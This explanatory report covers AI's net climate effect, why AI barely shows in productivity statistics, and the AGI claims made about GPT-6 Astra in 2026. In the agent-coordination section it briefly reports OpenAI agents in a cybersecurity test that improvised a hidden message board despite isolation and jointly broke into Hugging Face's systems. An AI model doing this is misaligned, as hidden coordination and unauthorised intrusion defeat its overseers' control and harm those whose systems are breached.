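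Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use in these projections because the IEA expects power to get cleaner. Its figures imply that each kilowatt-hour used in a data centre caused about 0.43 kg of carbon dioxide in 2024 and will cause about 0.29 kg in 2035. If power got no cleaner, the electricity projected for 2035 would release about 520 million tonnes. That is a real risk, since the agency expects that by 2030 natural gas will supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for American AI data centres, and coal about half in China, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*. In the European Union, renewables would supply nearly 70 per cent of data-centre electricity.

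The estimates also exclude emissions from backup generators, which usually burn diesel, and from making the chips, steel and cement that go into a data centre. e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* says that AI's full carbon footprint is likely to be far higher.

Technology companies publish their own emissions totals, but these are hard to compare with the IEA's. Google reported 11.5 million tonnes for 2024, 51 per cent more than in 2019, and Microsoft reported a 23 per cent rise since 2020. Both totals include offices, devices and suppliers, and neither company separates out AI. Contracts for renewable electricity also lower both totals, even when a data centre draws power from a grid that burns gas. Across the industry, such contracts cover the equivalent of almost half the electricity that data centres use. Electricity use is a simpler guide, and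 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used about 110 TWh in their data centres in 2024, up 20 per cent in a year.

### What AI might save

The IEA's estimate of the savings starts from cases where AI has already cut energy use. Software that controls a building's heating and cooling can save around 10 per cent of the energy. Better routes and driving habits save 5 to 10 per cent of a vehicle's fuel, and a better fuel mix can make a cement plant more than 2 per cent more efficient. The agency then assumes that such applications spread across whole sectors. For example, if 40 per cent of buildings adopt a system that saves 10 per cent, all buildings together save 4 per cent.

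In this "Widespread Adoption Case", AI would save 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, which Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports is around 5 per cent of energy-related emissions. Spread over ten years, a 5 per cent cut would take about half a percentage point off the yearly growth in emissions, which was about 0.8 per cent in 2024. If underlying growth stayed at that rate, emissions would still rise, but more slowly, so the gain would be valuable but incremental.

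Whether AI cuts more emissions than it causes depends mostly on how many companies adopt the applications that reduce emissions. The case studies are well documented, but the IEA warns that nothing now under way would ensure widespread adoption, and that the total effect in 2035 could be marginal. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was the biggest obstacle. Many buildings and factories also lack the connected equipment that the software needs. In many countries, regulators let electricity companies earn a return on what they spend on physical equipment, so the companies have little reason to choose software that does the same job more cheaply.

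The IEA includes the growth of data centres in the main scenarios of its annual outlook, but leaves out the emissions cuts AI might bring because it considers them too uncertain.

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger estimate, that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. The economist Nicholas Stern led the British government's 2006 review of the costs of climate change, and his co-authors include staff of the consultancy Systemiq. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* says this cut would outweigh the emissions from the electricity used by all AI, including AI unrelated to climate.

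The estimate covers three sectors that produce nearly half of global emissions:

| Sector | Possible saving in 2035, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 |
| Food | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Road transport | 0.5 to 0.6 |

Food accounts for nearly all the difference between the low and high totals. The food savings depend on AI helping to make meat and dairy substitutes that are good and cheap enough for people to switch. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether hundreds of millions of people change what they eat, and only a little on computing power.

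Stern and colleagues get a bigger number than the IEA partly because their estimate covers more. The IEA counts only existing applications, and only carbon dioxide from the sectors that use energy, such as transport and industry. Stern's group includes power generation, other greenhouse gases such as methane from cattle, and the faster spread of low-carbon products. The two estimates overlap in transport, so adding them would count some savings twice.

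### Would the saving have happened anyway?

An additional saving is an emissions cut that would not have happened without the AI system credited with it. Companies often report a larger figure. Google said, for example, that its Solar API, a mapping tool that estimates how much electricity solar panels would produce on a given roof, would "help enable partners" to cut emissions by 6 million tonnes. That is the total saving from the solar installations, according to Global Warming is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI’s Climate Benefits* (2026), but many of the owners would presumably have installed panels anyway. If one installation in 20 happened only because of the tool, the additional saving would be 300,000 tonnes.

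The same question arises when a company could have used simpler technology. If AI cuts a building's heating bill by 10 per cent and a programmable thermostat would have cut it by 6 per cent, AI's additional saving is only 4 percentage points.

Ketan Joshi, a climate and energy analyst, checked the evidence behind 154 claims that AI would benefit the climate overall. Most came from technology companies, and some from institutions such as the IEA. Green Web Foundation's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026) says that 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic papers, 38 per cent cited weaker sources and 36 per cent cited no evidence.

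Environmental groups commissioned the audit and publicised it with the claim that 74 per cent of the companies' claims are unproven, as in Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026). That percentage appears to be every claim that did not cite an academic paper. The lack of academic citations is a reasonable complaint about claims that companies use to defend a huge expansion, but it doesn't show that 74 per cent of them are false. "Hoax" also suggests an intent to deceive, which a count of citations cannot establish. A published paper doesn't prove an additional saving either. Google's wording is more careful than its critics allow, since "help enable" does not mean that the tool caused the whole saving, but a reader who sees 6 million tonnes beside the name of an AI tool will probably assume that it did.

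### The break-even point

A simple formula combines the two sides. Let S be the potential savings, E the emissions from data centres, and a the share of S that companies actually achieve and that would not have happened without AI. Then:

net saving = aS − E

The net saving is positive when a is greater than E/S, the ratio of data-centre emissions to savings. The IEA's 2025 report projected data-centre emissions of 300 million tonnes in 2035, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). With savings of 1.4 billion tonnes, a must exceed about 21 per cent. The newer projection of 350 million tonnes raises this threshold to 25 per cent.

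| Potential savings in 2035 (billion tonnes) | Data-centre emissions (billion tonnes) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (IEA) | 0.30 (2025 projection) | 21% |
| 1.4 (IEA) | 0.35 (2026 projection) | 25% |
| 1.4 (IEA) | 0.52 (if electricity gets no cleaner) | 37% |
| 3.2 (Stern and colleagues, low) | 0.35 | 11% |
| 5.4 (Stern and colleagues, high) | 0.35 | 6% |

If companies achieve half of the adoption in the IEA's case, and half of the resulting savings would have happened without AI, then a is 25 per cent and the net saving is zero.

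The formula overstates AI's emissions, because E includes other data-centre work, such as storing photos and streaming films. If AI caused half of the 350 million tonnes, its break-even share against the IEA's savings would be 12.5 per cent. But S counts only applications that cut emissions, and the formula leaves out the effect of oil and gas companies using AI to find and extract more fuel.

### Rebound

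A rebound effect occurs when people respond to a saving by using more. Suppose AI route planning cuts the fuel a van burns per kilometre by 8 per cent, and cheaper deliveries lead the company to drive 3 per cent further. The company then saves only 5.2 per cent of its fuel, about a third less than it would have without the extra driving. Some rebounds could wipe out the whole saving. The IEA gives the example of self-driving cars, which might use less fuel than ordinary ones but draw passengers away from buses and trains.

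AI itself shows how strong the effect can be. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because more people used AI and they used it for heavier work. Google says a typical text prompt to Gemini takes 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would use about 0.09 TWh a year, or roughly 0.02 per cent of what all data centres use. Generating a video can take a thousand times as much energy as answering a simple text question, and a billion such requests a day would use about 88 TWh a year, or 18 per cent. AI agents also add to the growth, since they can work for hours without anyone waiting for an answer.

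The biggest rebound could come from economic growth. The IEA started from projections by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, in which AI makes the world economy 1.3 to 3.8 per cent larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. It calculated that this would raise energy demand by 0.9 to 2.6 per cent, or 6 to 19 exajoules. It estimates that AI could save 13.5 exajoules, so growth alone could cancel the savings.

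If emissions rose in proportion to energy demand, the extra growth would add very roughly 0.3 to 0.9 billion tonnes a year. Adding that to data-centre emissions of 0.35 billion tonnes raises the break-even share from 25 per cent to between 46 and 89 per cent. This estimate probably overstates the problem, because much of the growth would come in service industries and in countries whose energy is getting cleaner. People would also be richer, a benefit that a carbon account leaves out. The IEA declines to combine its estimates into one net figure, because it is fairly confident about data centres but much less so about the savings and the growth.

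### Which AI saves and which AI emits

Most of the claims in Joshi's audit were about older kinds of machine learning, not chatbots and image generators, according to e-mc2.gr's *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. These older programs find patterns in a particular kind of data, such as the temperatures in a blast furnace, and use them to make predictions or adjust equipment. The IEA reports that many AI products now on sale to the energy industry still rely on such methods. These specialised models typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the largest general-purpose models, which the agency identifies as the main cause of growth in data-centre electricity use.

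According to Friends of the Earth's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026), the audit found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot was producing a "material, verifiable, and substantial" cut in emissions. This finding is more damaging than the 74 per cent figure, because a company could refute it with one good example.

It therefore makes sense to count emissions and savings separately for specialised and general-purpose models. If specialised models cause 1 per cent of data-centre emissions in 2035, or 3.5 million tonnes, companies would need to achieve only 0.25 per cent of the IEA's potential savings to offset them, so these models almost certainly save more than they emit. General-purpose models may cause around half of data-centre emissions by then, and so far they have no documented savings of any size. Combining the two makes the savings from specialised models look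 like a reason to build data centres for general-purpose ones, although a factory doesn't need chatbots to run its control software.

The balance depends more on whether a model is specialised or general-purpose than on whether it is generative. GenCast, a weather model, is generative but needs only a single chip to make a forecast. Forecasting can also cut emissions, as in Chile, where an AI model has reduced the amount of wind power that goes to waste. The IEA lists several such successes, including software that manages heating and cooling devices in 250,000 European buildings, but it describes most of them as individual cases rather than changes to whole energy systems.

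The two kinds of AI overlap somewhat. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, have also improved predictions of how materials behave. Energy companies rank a lack of digital skills as the top obstacle, and general-purpose models might help because they can write control software and clean up messy data for a factory that has no programmers. Some of the resulting savings would then be due to these models, but nobody has yet measured this effect.

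The IEA's figure of 1.4 billion tonnes also excludes anything AI might help to invent by 2035. Better batteries or working fusion plants could eventually cut emissions far more than adjusting boilers and delivery routes, but AI has not yet produced a better battery, and the first fusion plants would supply very little power before 2035.

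## Have technical advances reached the economic statistics?

Technical advances in AI have barely reached the economic statistics. US output per hour of work is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but the pickup began before ChatGPT existed, and nobody has shown how much of it comes from AI. Cures and clean energy are even harder to find in the figures, partly because AI has delivered so little of either yet and partly because economic output is a poor measure of both.

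### American productivity in late 2026

Labour productivity is the output of an average hour's work. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in American businesses outside farming, because output grew at 3.7 per cent while hours worked barely changed, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reported that on November 25 the government raised its estimate of economic growth in that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. The productivity figure will probably be revised up too.

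Quarterly productivity figures fluctuate, though, so longer periods are a better guide. Productivity grew only 2.1 per cent in the second quarter, and statisticians had first estimated 1.4 per cent.

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has grown about one and a half times as fast since 2019 as in the earlier period. If the faster rate lasted ten years, an hour's work would produce about 7 per cent more than at the old rate. That is a real improvement, but growth would still be far from several times faster. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots cannot explain the first three years of the pickup. The latest annual figure, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* confirms, is no better than the average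 since 2019, even though AI improved a great deal over the year.

Economists usually split growth in labour productivity into two main parts:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain (a fuller calculation also allows for workers' skills). Separating it out matters because companies are spending enormous sums on data centres, and that building boom can look like a payoff from the technology. If capital's share of income is 40 per cent and the boom makes capital per hour grow one percentage point faster, output per hour grows 0.4 points faster, even if no customer does anything useful with the AI.

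In 2025, Goldman Sachs found most of the productivity pickup in technology and related industries, such as scientific research, engineering and consulting, and among the fastest-growing companies, according to Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*. These industries have good uses for AI, but Goldman thought it premature to credit AI with all of the gain. Language models also build on years of investment in cloud computing and data, and it is hard to separate their benefits from those of the earlier investment.

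### Why electricity took forty years

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," a puzzle that became known as the Solow paradox. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David argued in reply that electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

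In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners packed the machines around the shaft, often on several floors, and had to keep the whole system turning even when they needed only one machine. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gain came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. But this required new buildings and a new way of organising production, and few owners wanted to scrap a plant that still ran.

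Computers seem to have followed a similar pattern. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, and firms that combined computers with decentralised decision-making gained three to five times as much as those that only bought the technology, according to earlier research summarised in *The Innovation Tax* (2026). A company that uses AI to write the same reports for the same monthly committee meeting has adopted the technology without reorganising its work, like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the shafts.

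The comparison with electricity may overstate the delay, because AI needs no new factory buildings and people have adopted it much faster than factories adopted motors. By June 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, 19 per cent of American employees were using AI at least a few times a week, according to a Gallup poll that Mint cites. Still, Solow saw computers in wide use too, without seeing their effect in the productivity statistics.

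### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve.

The dip comes mainly from accounting. Statisticians record a server as an investment, but when a company spends a year reorganising its work, retraining staff and cleaning up its data, they mostly record only the costs, even though the results will last.

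Suppose a company has 100 workers, each making one unit of goods a year. To get some value from AI, it takes 10 of them off production for two years to reorganise the work. In the third year they return to production, and the better organisation adds 5 units a year.

| | Goods made | Unrecorded investment | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 a year | 10 a year | 0.90 |
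| Year 3 onwards | 105 a year | 0 | 1.05 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the first two years, though people are working as well as before. From the third year it is 5 per cent above its starting level, and the gain seems unexplained because no statistics show the investment behind it. The company gave up 20 units of goods for the reorganisation, so it doesn't break even until the end of year 6.

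The effect can be large for a whole economy. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports that when Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson included unrecorded investment of this kind, American total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than in the official figures. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports some direct evidence for AI. In US Census Bureau data, industrial firms that adopted it tended to have disruptions to production at first, and most did better later.

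The theory is easy to abuse, however. A failed project also begins with costs and no benefits, so anyone with a disappointing AI investment can claim it is at the bottom of the J, and only time can show whether that is true. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) suggests that investors may already be paying for the upswing while the economy is still in the dip.

### Weak links

Delay is one reason to expect little effect in the statistics so far. The gains may also stay small even after companies have reorganised, because most products need several kinds of work and AI speeds up only some of them.

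Economists often describe this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For two equally important tasks, done in amounts x₁ and x₂, output Y is:

Y = (½x₁^ρ + ½x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. If σ is very large, the tasks are interchangeable and output is simply their average. If σ is close to zero, output is whichever amount is smaller. Many economists use a value of 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1 and simplifies the formula to:

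Y = 2 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂)

Suppose the two tasks are analysing data and running experiments, and a laboratory does one unit of each, so its output, Y, is 1. If AI makes analysis ten times more productive, output rises to 2 / (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. Unlimited analysis would raise it only to 2. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from faster drug design. If the tasks were interchangeable, the tenfold improvement would raise output to 5.5.

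The laboratory can do better if it moves some of the analysts to experiments.

| Analysis becomes | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if workers move to where they are most useful |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times more productive | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Infinitely productive | 2 | 4 |

Moving analysts to bench work doubles the maximum gain from AI, but it is slow because they have to learn the work and the laboratory needs more benches. So a good part of the gain may arrive only as fast as people can change jobs.

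The conclusion depends heavily on σ. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) also use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, but note that published estimates range from below one to above one. If σ were above one, there would be no ceiling, because enough analysis could make up for any shortage of experiments. That might be true of some office work, but it is hard to believe of clinical trials.

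The same logic applies to whole industries. *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), a column in the Korea Times, argues that AI could raise productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but that these make up only about 20 per cent of the American and British economies. Doubling their productivity would therefore raise total output by 20 per cent. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to American growth of around 2 per cent, though the column presents it as a disappointment. With σ at 0.5 the gain would be only about 13 per cent, because people would not want twice as many contracts and bank loans while care homes and building sites worked at the old pace.

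### Acemoglu's 0.7 per cent, and a much higher estimate

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. It uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity by roughly that part's share of the economy times the proportional cost saving.

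1. About 20 per cent of the economy's work, by value, consists of tasks that AI could do or help with.

2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of that work within ten years. This leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks.

3. AI saves about 27 per cent of the labour cost of each task. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the saving is roughly 15 per cent.

4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15 per cent gives about 0.7 per cent.

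That is the total gain over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu thought the true figure might be even lower, because researchers had mostly tested AI on easy-to-learn tasks, and harder tasks that depend on context would come later. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) both single out this part of his argument.

The estimate is out of date because its inputs describe the AI of 2023. The 27 per cent is the average of two experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time people spent on short writing tasks by about 40 per cent. In the other, an AI assistant made call-centre workers 14 per cent more productive. The 23 per cent came from a study of software that interprets images. Models in 2026 can do far more. On GDPval, a test built on the kinds of assignments professionals do, they match or beat the professionals on a very high share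 of tasks, according to Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026). This changes the share of work AI can do and the saving on each task, and cheaper models also make more uses profitable. These advances do much less for physical work, or for jobs where the hard part is knowing how a particular organisation operates.

A high estimate comes from a paper by Korinek and colleagues, which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026. The paper works out the consequences of three assumptions about AI but assigns no probability to any of them. The shares of tasks in the table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

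| Scenario | Tasks done with AI by 2030 | US output in 2030, compared with no AI | Unemployment in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Hardly changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

The modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate for output, which is higher than 0.7 per cent because it includes extra investment. In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15 per cent a year by 2030. Using AI for more tasks is not enough to reach that rate. In Acemoglu's formula, saving 15 per cent on a third of all tasks gives a gain of only 5 per cent. The rest has to come from much larger savings on each task and a great deal of new investment, and the formula becomes unreliable when the changes are that big.

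Faster science contributes very little in any of the three scenarios. The group assumed that AI would automate much of the thinking in research but that physical work would still hold it back, and found that new ideas raised labour productivity by well under 1 per cent by 2030. This is probably too low, as the group says, because the model leaves out some of the ways better research could speed up automation. It also leaves out rapid progress in robots. But it is striking that economists at an AI company modelled growth of 15 per cent a year and attributed almost none of it to discoveries. The promises about medicine and energy mostly concern the years after 2030.

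Almost all the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, so the lack of a large effect in the 2026 statistics is consistent with all of them. Acemoglu doesn't seem to rule out large effects. In July 2026 he was among more than 200 people who signed an open letter asking governments to prepare for an economic change "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The letter does not mention any revision to his estimate of 0.7 per cent.

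### Waiting for agents, or for organisations?

Weak links explain why a powerful tool may have little effect, but AI agents might eventually do every task in the chain. Google DeepMind economists Alex Imas and Andrew Koh and their colleague Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, argue that the economy will change most when agents learn to work together. They made this argument in October 2026 in an essay, *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, and a paper, *Organizing Intelligence*.

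Imas and colleagues distinguish competence (how well an agent does a task) from coordination (how well it works with others). In their example, which uses the same formula as the two-task laboratory, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing gets a combined score of 1.8, as does a writer with the opposite skills. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so it scores 5. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would beat each of these people alone but lose to the firm. A thousand copies of it would still average 4, because they have the same strengths and weaknesses.

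Coordination sets how large a firm can usefully grow. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

Here c is the firm's average coordination score. The best firm size is 6 workers when c is 0.75, the level of the human specialists, 34 when it is 0.95, and 174 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above there is no best size, because every additional worker makes the others more productive. Making the AI more competent raises a firm's output but doesn't change its best size. Once agents pass the threshold of 1, a single huge all-AI firm could take over a large market, perhaps suddenly.

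Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and admit that the formula is a little ad hoc. The evidence is mixed on how far today's agents are from the threshold. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on an open mathematical problem, and its researcher Noam Brown said he wouldn't give the number of agents even 10 per cent of the credit, because they tended to work separately. But in a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated improvised a hidden message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents jointly broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, though according to Infobae even they got in one another's way. Agents seem to coordinate better when they can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, which is rarely possible when running a business.

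In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what the models can do. A reader's comment on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, gives an example. An AI might rewrite a piece of shared software to run three times faster, but the new version could still fail review because colleagues would have to understand and trust it first.

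The two arguments differ over whether AI can bypass slow organisations. If agents could run whole firms, customers could switch to those firms, and nobody would need to persuade the reviewers. This might happen in software or finance, but it is much less likely in medicine and energy, where many delays come from outside the firm. A firm of perfectly coordinated agents would still have to wait for patients to finish a 52-week trial or for a grid operator to approve a connection.

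Some companies have started to reorganise. Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to 60,000 employees, a quarter of its workforce. In November 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained that he wants those who stay to direct AI agents, and that the offer was for people who do not want that job. This looks more like a factory giving each machine its own electric motor than one only replacing its steam engine. The J-curve predicts that this kind of reorganisation will cost money before it brings gains.

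### Surveys, revenue and Robin Hanson's doubts

If Imas is right, AI will affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. Studies that DeepMind's researchers collected found that employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 7.7 to 19 per cent and starting pay by 4.2 per cent, while experienced workers kept their jobs and pay. These are correlations, and other things, such as interest rates, also changed in those years. Labour's share of American output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, but it has been drifting down since about 2000.

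Anthropic studied 58 of its American business customers and found that only two had cut any of their own jobs because of AI. About two thirds had slowed their hiring, and nine had reduced their use of outside suppliers, Infobae reports. Output per hour can rise when firms slow hiring and keep output steady, which fits a quarter in which output grew and hours did not. But the sample is small, and customers of an AI company are probably keener on AI than most firms. US job openings also rose in September, to 7.5 million.

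In an earlier, bleaker survey, an AI initiative at MIT reported in 2025 that 95 per cent of 52 organisations had seen no return on their AI projects. That survey predates most of today's agents. The J-curve would predict the same result for projects in their first year or two, but the result would also look the same if the projects were failing.

Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, thinks AI may become superb at a few subjects and still change little else. On Overcoming Bias, he compares AI companies to a nation that trains most of its people in mathematics and tries to get rich by selling mathematical consulting to a world that wants little of it. He finds it plausible that AI has improved fastest at mathematics and coding because answers there are easy to check, much as weather models improved because forecasts are soon tested against the actual weather. He would expect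 even a sudden, large improvement in those subjects to take decades to spread through the economy.

Hanson offers three pieces of evidence. Programmers' total pay has not noticeably risen, though economists would clearly expect it to if AI had made programmers much more productive. AI does not seem to be improving most other jobs much. AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what would justify their spending.

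The point about programmers is the weakest. Their total pay should rise only if cheaper software leads customers to buy a lot more of it. If coding is a weak link of the kind described above, with σ at 0.5, doubling its productivity would cut spending on it by nearly 30 per cent. So total pay could stay flat whether productivity rose a lot or not at all. Another reader of Hanson's blog argues that it is too soon to expect an effect, because programmers have known how useful agents are for only about a year, and most companies haven't yet made a yearly hiring plan that takes this into account.

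Hanson gives no figures for revenue. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts about $100 billion a year in combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a plateau before the summer, but it doesn't show what has happened since. Hanson's point about the gap between revenue and spending is better supported. The Korea Times puts the cost of building AI infrastructure at $2.4 trillion, which is 24 years of the two companies' revenue at July's rate. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the ratio for the whole industry is lower, but investors are clearly counting on very fast growth.

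Revenue of $100 billion equals only about 0.3 per cent of American output. Customers may gain much more from AI than they pay for it, and any such gain should eventually show up in their productivity. For now, it would be easy to miss in figures that can move by more than a percentage point from one quarter to the next.

### What output figures leave out

Even a great success in medicine might barely show up in the economic statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures the goods and services an economy produces, but not how long people live. Suppose a town of 1,000 people produces $60 million a year, or $60,000 each, and a new drug raises the population to 1,050 by keeping alive 50 retired people who would otherwise have died. Unless their spending leads the town to produce more, output per person falls to about $57,100, which makes the town look poorer.

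The drug itself may also lower GDP, because recorded health care spending falls if a cheap cure replaces years of expensive treatment. Statisticians try to adjust for better quality, but a cure is very hard to price. The Korea Times lists longer life among the ways AI could slow growth, since a country with more old people needs more carers and bigger pensions, particularly if treatments for dementia lag behind those for other diseases.

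Economists can value longer life in other ways, for instance from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. Using that approach, *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimated that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to present and future Americans. That was more than three times annual US output at the time, and almost none of it would appear in GDP.

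Avoided climate damage is even harder to see in economic statistics. If a solar farm replaces a coal plant and sells the same electricity at the same price, output stays the same. The benefit is slightly less severe floods and heatwaves decades later, often in other countries, and statistical offices don't record avoided damage. GDP doesn't subtract actual damage either. When a flood destroys a house, the loss leaves GDP unchanged, and building a new one adds to it.

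Damage to production is the exception. If a monsoon forecast saves a harvest, the grain counts towards that year's farm output, though it would be very hard to tell how much of it was due to the forecast rather than good rain.

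## Would a cure or an energy breakthrough show that AI is close to general capability?

A cure or an energy breakthrough alone would not show that AI is close to general capability. A narrow system can produce a breakthrough, as AlphaFold did, and general intelligence does not guarantee one. People, the only clear example of general intelligence, have not cured Alzheimer's disease after more than a century of trying. A run of unrelated successes by one AI system, with little human steering, would be much better evidence. AI came closest to that in mathematics in autumn 2026, but in the same months it did badly on tests of open-ended research.

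### The September announcements

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next.

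Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without defining AGI. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in the company in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang had already made one such announcement that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

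The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal on AGI, replied on September 10 with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither man had named a test or a threshold, and that researchers have never agreed on one. It compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation. Astra has strong results on several of the abilities these tests cover, but nobody has tested it directly on others. One of the tests, the coffee test, requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

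The society's list also includes ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, and Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. They would accept success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. One of the ten is making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement, so even a cure for Alzheimer's would count as only one success.

Definitions of AGI vary as much as the tests. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote two that OpenAI has used, one from its charter and one from a leaked agreement with Microsoft, and argue that the vagueness helps people who use the term to raise money. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turn AGI into a score from 0 to 100 per cent, based on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks,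 stresses how efficiently a system learns. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, chose a deliberately limited definition that leaves out physical work and dealing with people in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

| Source | AGI is | Would one AI-made cure be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No, because drug discovery is a small part of that work |
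| OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft | A system that can generate $100 billion in profit | Perhaps, if the drug sold well enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult | No, and hardly any well-educated adult has cured a disease |
| ARC Prize | A system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | No, because a cure does not show how efficiently the system learned |
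| One Useful Thing | AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | No, because it is one task |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates a system's breadth from its level of skill, which most of these definitions combine. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Judged by breadth alone, AGI arrived years ago, he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A cure would show that a system had reached a very high level at something, as a calculator has, but not how many other things it could do. Few people now use the term AGI as generously as Agüera y Arcas does. It usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, which requires both breadth and skill.

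### One test, two scores

The benchmark behind much of the September excitement was ARC-AGI-3. It puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to find out what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished a level. A model that takes many actions to succeed therefore scores lower than one that quickly works out the game.

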